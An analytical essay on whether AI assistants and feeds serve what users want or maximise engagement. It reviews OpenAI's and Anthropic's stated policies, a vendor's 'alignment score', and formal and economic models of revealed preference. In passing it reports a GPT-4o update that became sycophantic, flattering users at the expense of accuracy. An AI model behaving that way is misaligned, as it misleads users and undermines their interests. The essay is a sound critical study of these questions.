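# Claims that AI products serve what users want rather than engagement: what evidence could support them

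## What companies claim and what the terms mean

Companies that run social media feeds, AI assistants and chatbots can record users' clicks, time spent, messages and return visits in great detail. People usually call this logged activity engagement, and many companies have tuned their products for years to increase it. Critics object that a product can hold people's attention without benefiting them. Some companies now answer that their products serve what users want instead, and a few call this a kind of "alignment", the word AI researchers use for getting a system to do what people intend. This answer usually combines several claims that need different evidence.

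OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. It says OpenAI cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether users return within a day, a week or a month, and takes this as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". The share of users who return within such a period is called retention. A return visit is logged behaviour just as a click is, so OpenAI rejected two measures of engagement but kept a third, and "not engagement" is too loose a summary of its position. That position is consistent if return visits track usefulness better than time spent does, which is a question about usage data.

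### Advertising and time spent

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads for adults in the United States on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles. One includes the statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Another is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

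Two days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer reported record numbers of daily and weekly users of the same product in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She argued that as AI systems "move from novelty to habit", usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the economics of the platform. This does not contradict the principle, because a company can profit from increased use without optimizing its product for time spent. But her essay shows that OpenAI benefits financially from habitual use, which is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own statements.

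By the end of August 2026, OpenAI's advertising business had reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) repeated the company's promises on labelling, independent answers, privacy and user control, but left out the line on time spent. The omission means little, since OpenAI also wrote that the ads principles still guide it. The weakness of its evidence matters more. OpenAI reported that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", and in an update of 26 March it had reported no impact on consumer trust metrics and low rates of users dismissing ads, but it gave no definitions or figures in either report.

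OpenAI's wording on time is not uniform either. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes one commitment in it as an intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The January principle rules out optimising for time spent at all, whereas the Model Spec commitment, as summarised there, rules out only optimising for time that doesn't benefit users, and somebody has to decide which time that is. The commitment also covers less of the product. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model, while people also use memory, custom instructions and other features around it.

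Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Slashdot reported that Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had taken the opposite course on advertising. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company pledged to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return, and that such metrics "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful". OpenAI, by contrast, counts return visits as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic's pledge removes one incentive but leaves others, because the company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and a subscriber who stops coming back will presumably cancel. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its policy and promised to be open about its reasons if it did.

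### Engagement and three kinds of preference

Suppose a man opens a video app in bed to watch one clip and is still watching an hour later. The hour the app logs is engagement. If an analyst concludes that he wanted to watch for an hour, that is a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what a person chooses or does. If he says in an in-app survey that he would like fewer such clips, that is a stated preference, as is a setting he chooses or an instruction he gives. His reflective preference is what he would endorse after thinking about it, whether before he picked up the phone or the next morning.

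He might later regret the hour, or he might decide that it was just what he needed after a bad day. In the second case, his reflective preference would match his logged behaviour rather than his survey answer. People dispute whether the reflective preference should be called the "real" one. If he gave a clip a thumbs-up while it played, that was an in-the-moment rating, made before he knew how late he would get to sleep.

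The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on what people buy at given prices and incomes, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they feel.

At least one company uses the idea of reflective preference in its training documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, asks Claude not to foster excessive engagement or reliance where this is not in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own skills. This standard is difficult to check because what a person would endorse is hypothetical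 and doesn't appear in server logs. The document also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

A feature that Anthropic released in July 2026 comes closer to asking users directly. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a dashboard where people can see when and for what they use Claude, set quiet hours, schedule break reminders, and consider whether their use fits their goals. At launch it did not show total time. Anthropic also promised to use the information in the dashboard for no other purpose, which is good for privacy but means that whatever users conclude there cannot become evidence about the product.

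### What "behavioural alignment" can mean

The phrase has at least three uses, and a result obtained under one of them is easy to present as support for another.

In the first use, a model is aligned if its outputs match a written specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models this way. They wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a note on what compliance would look like. A second model graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the conversations and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Other models, up to GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored in between. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often each kind of case arises. Chan, in *Transparency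 into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that every developer with a published specification should report how closely its models follow it.

Such scores show how closely a model follows a document. Whether they also show that it does what users want depends on the document. In one of Guo and Wolfe's examples, a developer has told a bot to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three in order to choose one for a partner. The bot complies with the document by giving one haiku, even though the user wanted three.

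Researchers who use models as stand-ins for human subjects mean something different. They give a model the gambles or bargaining games that psychologists give to people and check whether its choices resemble human ones. A model that matched human choices perfectly would also reproduce human impatience, and the match would not prove that it serves its users.

Behavioural alignment, when claimed for a feed or chatbot sold to the public, means that the product's observable behaviour fits what its users want. Neither a compliance score nor a resemblance to human choices establishes this.

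"Stated versus revealed preference" is also used in research that compares the values models state with the ones they act on. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and then gave them concrete cases. In one case, a nurse walks into the room, and the model must choose "she" or "he" for the next sentence. They used 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and compared how often a model favoured a principle in the abstract with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two frequencies differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the study measured models' consistency and not users' preferences, it can neither support nor undermine a claim that a product gives people what they want.

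### Four claims in one

A company that says its product serves users rather than engagement may be making an objective claim, meaning a claim about its own aims: what it trains the product for, which version it selects, and how it decides what to ship. The evidence for such a claim is inside the company, in the training signals and the metrics teams used to judge A/B tests (experiments that give random groups of users different versions and compare a metric). The most useful records would show what the company chose when satisfaction and usage moved in opposite directions. A public statement of intent is testimony that carries some weight, but nobody can check it by using the product.

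A conduct claim is about what the product does in given situations, such as when a user tries to end a conversation or asks for praise of a bad plan. Outsiders can test this by creating the situation many times and scoring the responses by rules they set beforehand. The results will not establish the product's objective. For example, a chatbot might let users leave without pressure because its maker found that this makes them more likely to return.

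The preference claim is that users, when suitably asked, prefer the product to a version built for engagement. Testing it requires that second version, or something close to it, so a high satisfaction score for one product is not enough. How and when users are asked also matters, because a person may judge an answer differently on first reading it than a week after acting on it.

The last claim is the benefit claim, that the product leaves users better off, either by their own later judgement or on a measured outcome such as sleep or exam results. Heavy users of a chatbot differ from light users before they start using it, so the best evidence is a trial that randomly assigns people to use the product, use another version or go without. Users can prefer a product that benefits them less. For example, a language tutor that corrects every mistake may teach better but be less popular.

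OpenAI's statement of August 2025 looks like this when split into its main sentences:

| What OpenAI wrote, in paraphrase | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| We build ChatGPT to help you thrive in the ways you want | Objective, with a promise of benefit | Training and launch criteria; outcomes for users |
| Our goal is to help you use your attention well, not to hold it | Objective | Decisions where the two conflicted |
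| We care more about whether you did what you came for than about time or clicks | Objective | How OpenAI measures a finished task, and what weight it gives that measure |
| We watch whether you return, because return shows usefulness | Objective, plus an inference to benefit | The weight given to retention; a measure of usefulness other than return |
| Our goals match yours: if ChatGPT helps, you will subscribe | Benefit, tied to an incentive | Whether people who subscribe are those it helped |
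| Less time is often a sign that it worked | Benefit | A way to tell finished tasks from abandoned ones |
| An update made the model too agreeable; we rolled it back and changed how we use feedback | Conduct, then objective | Tests before and after; the new use of feedback |
| We remind you to take breaks, and ChatGPT should help you think through a break-up, not decide it | Conduct | Repeated trials by outsiders |
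| We ask whether we would feel reassured if someone we love turned to ChatGPT | Objective | Who judges, and on which conversations |

Most of the statement concerns objectives, the kind of claim that outsiders are least able to check. OpenAI could also "care more" about finished tasks than about clicks and still give clicks some weight. In the sentence on subscriptions, OpenAI claims that people will pay for ChatGPT if it helps them. For its revenue to be evidence of benefit, people would have to pay only if ChatGPT helps them, but people also pay for things out of habit.

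Conduct is the easiest part to test. Anyone can ask ChatGPT about a break-up and see what it does, or chat long enough to learn whether a reminder appears. OpenAI's admission that an update to GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 was too agreeable shows that conduct can depart from a sincerely held objective. Researchers call this excessive agreeableness sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

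OpenAI makes no preference claim in the statement, since it does not report that users, given the choice, preferred this ChatGPT to one tuned for time spent. The test OpenAI set itself at the end is whether its staff would feel reassured if a loved one turned to ChatGPT for support.

### A vendor's "alignment score"

Some firms offer to measure directly whether a product serves what users want. One, Clarity, sells software that keeps a profile of each user of a client's product, which it calls a self-model, and uses it to compute an "alignment score". The company presents the score as a better guide than engagement and promotes it for predicting retention.

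The claims come from promotional pages that direct readers to Clarity's own product, under the byline "Robert Ta's Self-Model", chief executive and co-founder. The pages sit on a generic hosting address, so their link to the company rests on what they contain. Ta, in *The Alignment Score, Explained*, defines the score as a weighted sum:

Alignment = w₁ × coherence + w₂ × convergence + w₃ × depth

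Coherence is how far the beliefs in the profile agree with one another, convergence is whether the profile is settling down over time, and depth is how much it contains. Ta writes that their weights vary by domain, but that coherence generally matters most, followed by convergence and then depth. In his worked example, the components are 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73 and the total is 0.847. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce that total, but so would others. All three components describe the profile, and none measures whether the user got what they wanted. A coherent, stable and detailed profile would be just as useful to a company that wanted to keep people scrolling.

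In *Measuring What Matters*, Ta defines the score differently, as a weighted match between each output and the user's needs in depth, relevance, tone and prior knowledge. He reports that this version has a correlation of 0.78 with retention, compared with 0.31 for engagement (the ratio of daily to monthly users) and 0.23 for accuracy. He attributes the figures to "the correlation study" but gives no sample size, method, data or link. On the other page, he claims that users who score above 0.84 stay at 3.2 times the rate of users below 0.60. He gives no data for this claim either, and he calls the threshold "illustrative" in one place on that page but says in another that it is not arbitrary. As published, these figures are promotional claims without supporting evidence.

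The argument is circular, so better data would not fix it. Ta objects that engagement cannot separate value from habit, or an engaged user from a trapped one. Retention has the same defect, because it counts everyone who comes back, for whatever reason. If coming back is good evidence of value, a company can count returns and needs no replacement for logged behaviour, but if it is poor evidence, a high correlation with it does not show that the score measures value. Ta would need to compare the score with something other than usage, such as users' considered judgement some weeks later or an independent check on whether the task got done.

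Part of the correlation may also come from how depth is defined. In the first definition, depth rises with the number of interactions behind the profile, and people who stay longer have more interactions. Ta's recommended metrics include "switching cost growth", which he takes as a sign that the product's understanding of the user is growing. Switching costs make a product harder to leave, so a client who adopted that metric would be counting lock-in as alignment.

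Ta advertises a warning of which users are about to cancel, two to four weeks ahead of the usual metrics. Such a forecast could still be worth paying for because it would help the client's revenue, but a claim about serving users would need another kind of evidence. When Ta discusses what users want, he returns to engagement. In *Stated vs Revealed Preferences in AI*, he reports, again without data, that 68% of users who asked for concise output actually preferred detail, and he recommends treating the stated preference as a first guess to be corrected by behaviour. He describes the 68% once as users who chose detailed responses when they had the option, and once as users who engaged more deeply with them. Choosing the detailed response is at least some evidence of preference, but deeper engagement may only reflect the time it takes to read a longer answer.

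## Why usage data alone cannot show what users want

Like Clarity, most feeds and recommendation systems treat longer or deeper use as a sign of preference, because companies have far more data on what people do than on anything else about them. Inferring preferences from usage logs requires an assumption about how people choose. That assumption is reasonable for some products, but even a well-intentioned company may be unable to tell from its logs whether its own product is one of them.

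### Two selves in one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a mathematical model of this problem. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take them away. The platform in the model tries to make its users as well off as possible, and goes wrong only because it infers what they want from what they do.

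In the model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. Four quantities matter:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the forward-looking side, for as long as that side is interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- **q**, the "span", is the probability after each item that the forward-looking side still wants more.
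- **p**, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session then has two parts. At first the forward-looking side is getting something out of the items. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one is worth v − W after subtracting what the user gave up for it. Once that interest runs out, the user would like to leave but can't always do so, because the impulsive side keeps moving on with probability p. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives:

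Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user's forward-looking side also determines whether they open the app, based on what tends to happen afterwards. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose that W = 1 and v = 2 for two feeds. On feed A, q = 0.9 and p = 0, so the average session lasts 10 items and the user's utility is 10. On feed B, q = 0.8 and p = 5/6. The user has had enough after 5 items on average but then watches another 5, so the average session also lasts 10 items. The first 5 items add 5 to the user's utility and the rest subtract 5, which leaves 0. A platform that compares average session lengths would conclude that the feeds are equally good.

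Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths would help in this case, but not in general. In the model, both parts of a session end by the same kind of random process, so swapping the values of p and q leaves the distribution unchanged. If feed B had q = 5/6 and p = 0.8 instead, its session lengths would have the same distribution as before, but the user's utility would be 2.

### More engagement until the user quits

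Now suppose that the platform can change only the moreishness of feed B. The equations give these results:

| Moreishness p | Average session, in items | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A team that judged its A/B tests by session length would count every step from 0 to 5/6 as a success. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.1 that this problem does not depend on these particular numbers. When a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as the user still gets something out of a visit, the platform can lengthen the session by making the content slightly more moreish, so it has reason to continue until the user gets nothing.

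If the platform goes any further, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people, often among the heaviest users, who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts. The platform would see a long run of improvements and then a sudden collapse, with no warning in the session data. With real users the collapse would be more gradual, because people have different alternatives and would leave at different points.

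Whether users leave also depends on how well they predict their own behavior. In the model, a user's forward-looking side correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. Someone who always believes they will watch "just one" would keep opening the app even after it starts making them worse off, and the platform would have even less evidence of what they want.

Higher engagement can be good for users. If a platform with no moreish content makes its items more valuable and keeps them interesting for longer, sessions get longer and users are better off. People can also value content that appeals to impulse. Suppose the average value of items on feed B rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The user then does best at a moreishness of about 0.55, where sessions last 6.2 items and utility is 6.5, compared with 5 items and a utility of 5 with no moreishness. Engagement peaks at about 0.90, where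 sessions last 14.5 items and utility has fallen to zero. A dashboard of session length would show a continuous rise, even though increases beyond 6.2 items make the user worse off.

Engagement and utility can also diverge when nobody is acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have sufficed. If W = 1 and p = 0, a tutorial with v = 3 and q = 0.5 takes 2 items on average and gives a utility of 4, while one with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 takes 10 items and gives a utility of 2. The user of the slower tutorial decides sensibly at every step but needs longer to get the job done. A chatbot that takes ten messages to do what could be done in two would produce the same pattern.

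Engagement is a fair guide to what users want if no content is very moreish (p is low) and all of it is about equally valuable (v varies little). A platform that maximises engagement will then come close to maximising utility, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a bound on the loss. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for the user produces sessions of 10 items, the loss is at most about 1.1 out of a utility of roughly 10. But a platform can't tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold. It can get some idea by suggesting breaks, since people who leave as soon as a break appears were probably staying on impulse. As Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, this inference relies on the designer's understanding of how breaks affect people.

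The model contains no data from a real platform and leaves out habit formation. It shows that a well-meaning company can be misled in this way, but not how often this happens.

### What people choose depends on what they are shown

Clicks raise a similar problem to time spent. Kleinberg and colleagues modelled how long a user stays, while Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, modelled which item a user picks. In their model, each item has "enrichment", its inherent value to the user, and "temptation", its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the options include activities off the platform.

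One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The rental record showed only that they had chosen to do something else on each of those evenings at home, but an analyst with no other information might have concluded that they did not want to see the film.

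A company can't serve people simply by recommending the most enriching items, because people may ignore them and do something less valuable elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues argue that the right recommendation depends on what the person would otherwise do. Someone who would otherwise be doomscrolling is better off with a fairly tempting programme of some value, while a student putting off revision may be best served by no recommendation at all. A viewing log doesn't record what the person would otherwise have done, so it can't show on its own whether a recommendation was right.

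The platform also helps produce the behaviour it measures. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which behaviour becomes training data, the trained algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. She argues that fast, emotional reactions are over-represented in such data because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. Her position paper doesn't measure the size of this effect, but it cites MusicLab, a 2006 online experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown artists and could see which ones earlier participants had downloaded. A few songs became dominant, but which ones varied widely between groups that started under identical conditions. Download counts therefore partly reflected early luck.

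### Any preference fits any behaviour

Without further assumptions, a company cannot separate what people want from their mistakes, however much data it has or however clever its algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers goals from the behaviour it observes.

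Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts. To give the observer the best chance, they assume it already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

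Even so, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the person values. For example, several explanations fit the hour that the man from the previous section spent watching videos in bed. He may have wanted to watch and acted accordingly. He may have wanted to sleep but been bad at stopping. It is even logically possible that he hated every minute and was perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

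Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, and the main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that these three are among the simplest:

- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
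- The person always does what is most rewarding, and what they find rewarding is whatever they in fact do.
- The person finds exactly that behaviour unrewarding and always picks the worst available action.

A company that equates engagement with preference assumes that users want whatever they do. This explanation is simple because it relabels the behaviour as the goal. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a realistic account of what someone wants from its exact opposite. Reversing both the person's values and the planner that turns those values into actions produces the same behaviour, and the program describing them is barely longer.

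The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally for their conjecture that realistic accounts of human beings are more complex than the degenerate ones. These weaknesses don't affect the basic result that any preference fits any behaviour.

People still often work out correctly what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what human beings tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which people did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They hope that a few modest assumptions combined with plenty of data could reveal much of what people want, and they call revealed preference an often acceptable approximation. A company can therefore use behaviour as evidence of what people want, but only together with some assumption about when people err.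 It can publish that assumption so that others can dispute it. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, state that they treat the preferences of a person's forward-looking side as the person's "actual" preferences.

### When choices do reveal preferences

Economists have long faced this problem in areas such as pensions. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's actual interests. Sometimes the two coincide: if a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, we can safely conclude that she prefers chocolate. The paper lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ, and all five are common online.

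Some of the clearest evidence that people's behavior doesn't always show what they want comes from defaults. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan at the same point. The new default is unlikely to have changed what so many people wanted from retirement. Autoplay is also a default, and the next video counts as watched unless the user stops it.

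When the costs and benefits of a choice fall at different times, a person can even reveal two contradictory preferences. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which a person counts everything in the future at half its value. Suppose the man with the phone does the same, and that putting it down at midnight costs him 4 in lost entertainment and brings him 6 the next day. At noon, both are in the future, so he values stopping at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to stop. At midnight, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so he values stopping at −4 + 3 = −1 and keeps watching. If he set a timer at noon and switched it off at midnight, the log would contain two deliberate but contradictory choices.

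Inexperience is another sign that people's behavior may not reflect what they want. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and after paying a fee, a customer is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early fees were mostly mistakes, so they did not show that customers were willing to pay for the convenience of being late. People learn quickly here because the penalty is immediate. They learn much less when feedback is slow or absent, as with saving for retirement.

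Complexity and marketing are the remaining conditions under which choices can fail to show what people want. Participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra funds on the menu. Funds that track the same share index can differ tenfold in their fees, and some customers choose the expensive ones partly because of branding.

By these standards, some uses of an AI assistant are quite informative. A person who asks for a spreadsheet formula, sees that it works and asks for another the next day has actively chosen the assistant and had immediate feedback. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not find out for years whether the advice was good. If both keep returning, a measure that treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction will count both as satisfied.

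Beshears and colleagues also suggest ways to get better evidence from behaviour. One is to remove the default and make people decide. When a firm required new employees to choose within 30 days whether to join its savings plan, about 95% made a choice. The share who joined was between the shares under the two defaults, slightly closer to the share under automatic enrolment. Another is to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. This works for credit card fees, where experience corrects mistakes. It may not work for a product that forms habits, because experienced users are the most affected by those habits.

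### Do return visits show value?

Some companies accept that time spent is a poor measure and look at return visits instead. OpenAI, for example, treats them as a sign of usefulness. A good argument for this is that users decide whether to open an app before its content can influence them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's forward-looking side makes that decision, and it stays away if it expects the visit to do more harm than good. A return visit would then reflect the judgement of the side that the company claims to serve.

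Even within the model, a user's return implies only that a visit has a utility of at least zero. The user of feed B, who gets a utility of zero, returns as reliably as the user of feed A, who gets 10.

The number of people who visit is more informative about value than session length, because people differ in what else they could be doing. With the earlier values, feed A attracts everyone whose alternative is worth no more than 2 per item, while the limit for feed B is 1. A change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away is therefore a bad sign, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend that platforms look for this pattern.

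Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, tried to turn this idea into a working method. The four researchers, all at Meta, start from the intuition that useful visits keep bringing people back for a long time, while the pull of an impulsive visit soon wears off. They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. The rate at which a user returns is:

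Rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is a base rate, the sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. The quantity α₁ is the average number of further visits that a past visit triggers through its impulsive appeal, and α₂ is the number it triggers through its usefulness. Both depend on what the user saw during the visit. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the method assumes that the impulsive effect fades faster (β₁ > β₂). By fitting the model to a user's history, a platform could learn which content brings that person back in the long run and recommend more of it.

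Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method can use the timing of visits to separate the fast and slow effects. In tests on simulated users, the method recovered both effects when the impulsive one faded four times as fast as the useful one, and recommendations based on it reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommendations based on engagement reached only about half of that when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer separate the two.

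The proof assumes that the content of a visit does not depend on when the user visited before, so it does not cover a feed that shows special content to lure back people who have been away. The method may also need a great deal of data. Agarwal and colleagues used about a million visits for a single user in the simulation that compared different fading rates. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits, although the researchers suggest pooling data from users who behave alike.

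More fundamentally, the method separates a slow effect from a fast one, and calling the slow effect "usefulness" is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A habit can also last for years. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour and that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals. They expect the method to get the general direction right more often than engagement does, and they cite earlier studies that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. They also warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making each session more impulsive. Retention is therefore as open to gaming as time spent if a company makes it a target.

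The argument for return visits assumes that people think before deciding to return, but often they don't. Agarwal and colleagues give picking up one's phone to check for notifications as an example of an impulsive response, and many visits begin that way. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos that people encounter through links on other sites, before they have had a chance to think ahead and decline.

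Lock-in is a different problem, because a locked-in user may be thinking clearly. If a user's friends have all moved to feed B, or an assistant holds years of notes that the user can't take elsewhere, the alternatives are worth less. If W falls from 1 to 0.8, the calculated utility of feed B rises from 0 to 2, and the user has a good reason to return even though the feed is no better. Return visits therefore reflect a product's value relative to the alternatives people have left.

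Dependence goes further, since past use can change how a person feels without the product. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this effect out of their definition of moreishness but note that formal models of addiction include it. According to figures for 2000 cited by Beshears and colleagues, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed to quit during the previous year, stopping for at least a day. Cigarettes had high retention even though most smokers wanted to quit. These figures don't show that feeds or chatbots resemble cigarettes in this respect. Testing that would require experiments in which people give up feeds or chatbots.

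Return visits can also understate a product's value. A person who used a chatbot to settle a dispute with a landlord and then no longer needed it would count as a lost user.

### Why should the reflective self decide?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people's plans show what they want better than their choices in the moment do. Defenders of choice can reasonably object that a man's decision to watch videos at midnight is as much his own as the plans he made at noon, and that midnight is when he is tired and wants to be entertained. People's plans for themselves are often unrealistic or made to impress. Perhaps the researcher who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched had never much wanted to watch it at home and only liked the idea of being someone who would.

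Some economists reject the division into two selves. According to Anwar and colleagues, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat temptation as an attribute of each option, in addition to its intrinsic value. Each person then has a single set of preferences and may prefer not to have a tempting option available. Robert Sugden objects to the idea that each of us has an inner rational self whose true preferences psychology distorts, and he would rather give people opportunities than correct their choices.

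There is also a political worry that, if behaviour doesn't settle what people want, a government or the company itself may get to say what they want. A firm that can declare some of its customers' choices mistaken has a good deal of power over them. Beshears and colleagues take this worry seriously, citing Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman on how poorly governments discern people's preferences. They write that if they had to choose between paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy "without hesitation".

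These are good reasons not to overrule people, but they don't make usage data a reliable record of what people want. When someone's choices conflict, as they do for the man who sets a timer and later switches it off, we can't respect both. In Gul and Pesendorfer's approach, putting a temptation out of reach is also a choice. Someone who deletes an app or pays for a blocker has therefore revealed a preference too, and a company that counts only minutes of use will miss it.

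A company that simply follows behaviour is not neutral either, because it has already decided whether the next video starts by itself and what that video will be. The retirement plans show how much such decisions can change what people do, even when they remain formally free to choose otherwise. A company that raises moreishness because users "choose" longer sessions favours their impulsive side, which is as much a judgement about them as favouring the other side would be.

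Beshears and colleagues propose a middle way, in which an institution advises people as a doctor advises patients and lets them ignore the advice without penalty. It would do this only when different measures of what people want tend to agree. When the measures are ambiguous or contradict each other, Beshears and colleagues side with Hayek and Friedman and would have the government withdraw. They had governments and employers in mind. A platform can't withdraw in the same way, because it has to show its users something, but it can keep autoplay off until a user asks for it, or offer a time limit that the user can remove.

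## Why survey answers alone cannot show it either

Companies can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour, and many platforms do this with short satisfaction surveys. Surveys can pick up things that usage logs miss, such as regret. But the answers depend on who replies and on how and when the company asks, and people often don't know what drives their own judgements.

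### Who answers and what they are asked

An in-app survey reaches only people who still use the app, so it misses anyone who has deleted it. Research samples have gaps too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went back to 1,500 paid crowdworkers who had rated AI models two years earlier, and 530 took part again. By then only 2.1% of these 530 had never used a language model, so their answers are poor evidence about people who avoid AI.

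Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. Each participant in that experiment talked to four models side by side, then rated each conversation on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and ranked all four. Although participants did both in the same sitting, their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Across the whole sample, both methods put the models in the same order, so this inconsistency matters less for averages than for claims about what a particular user wants.

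Participants also named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The average was $0.43 higher for a model tuned to their own past ratings than for a generic one. Nobody had to pay, so this is better evidence of which model they liked than of what they would spend.

### Answers people feel they ought to give

Some people won't answer a survey honestly because the answer would embarrass them. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, studied this with a conjoint experiment, in which 1,989 people from an American online sample judged hypothetical products that differed in purpose, price and other features. The purposes were administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Practical uses attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which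 suggests that something besides price deters people from these uses.

Respondents also believed that other people were more interested than they themselves were, and this gap was larger for the less popular purposes. Ash and colleagues infer that stigma keeps stated demand below real demand. When they correct for stigma, their estimate of the net value of a free romantic companion to consumers becomes positive.

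This correction relies on beliefs about other people, not on observed use. Respondents might overestimate other people's interest in AI partners for other reasons, such as having read news stories about them. Interviews make the stigma plausible. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, kept the relationship secret and found the secrecy the worst part of it. Another lied to artist friends about using AI at all. Still, people may admit things in an anonymous survey that they hide from friends. And even if demand is higher than people admit, they might want a companion app and wish they didn't.

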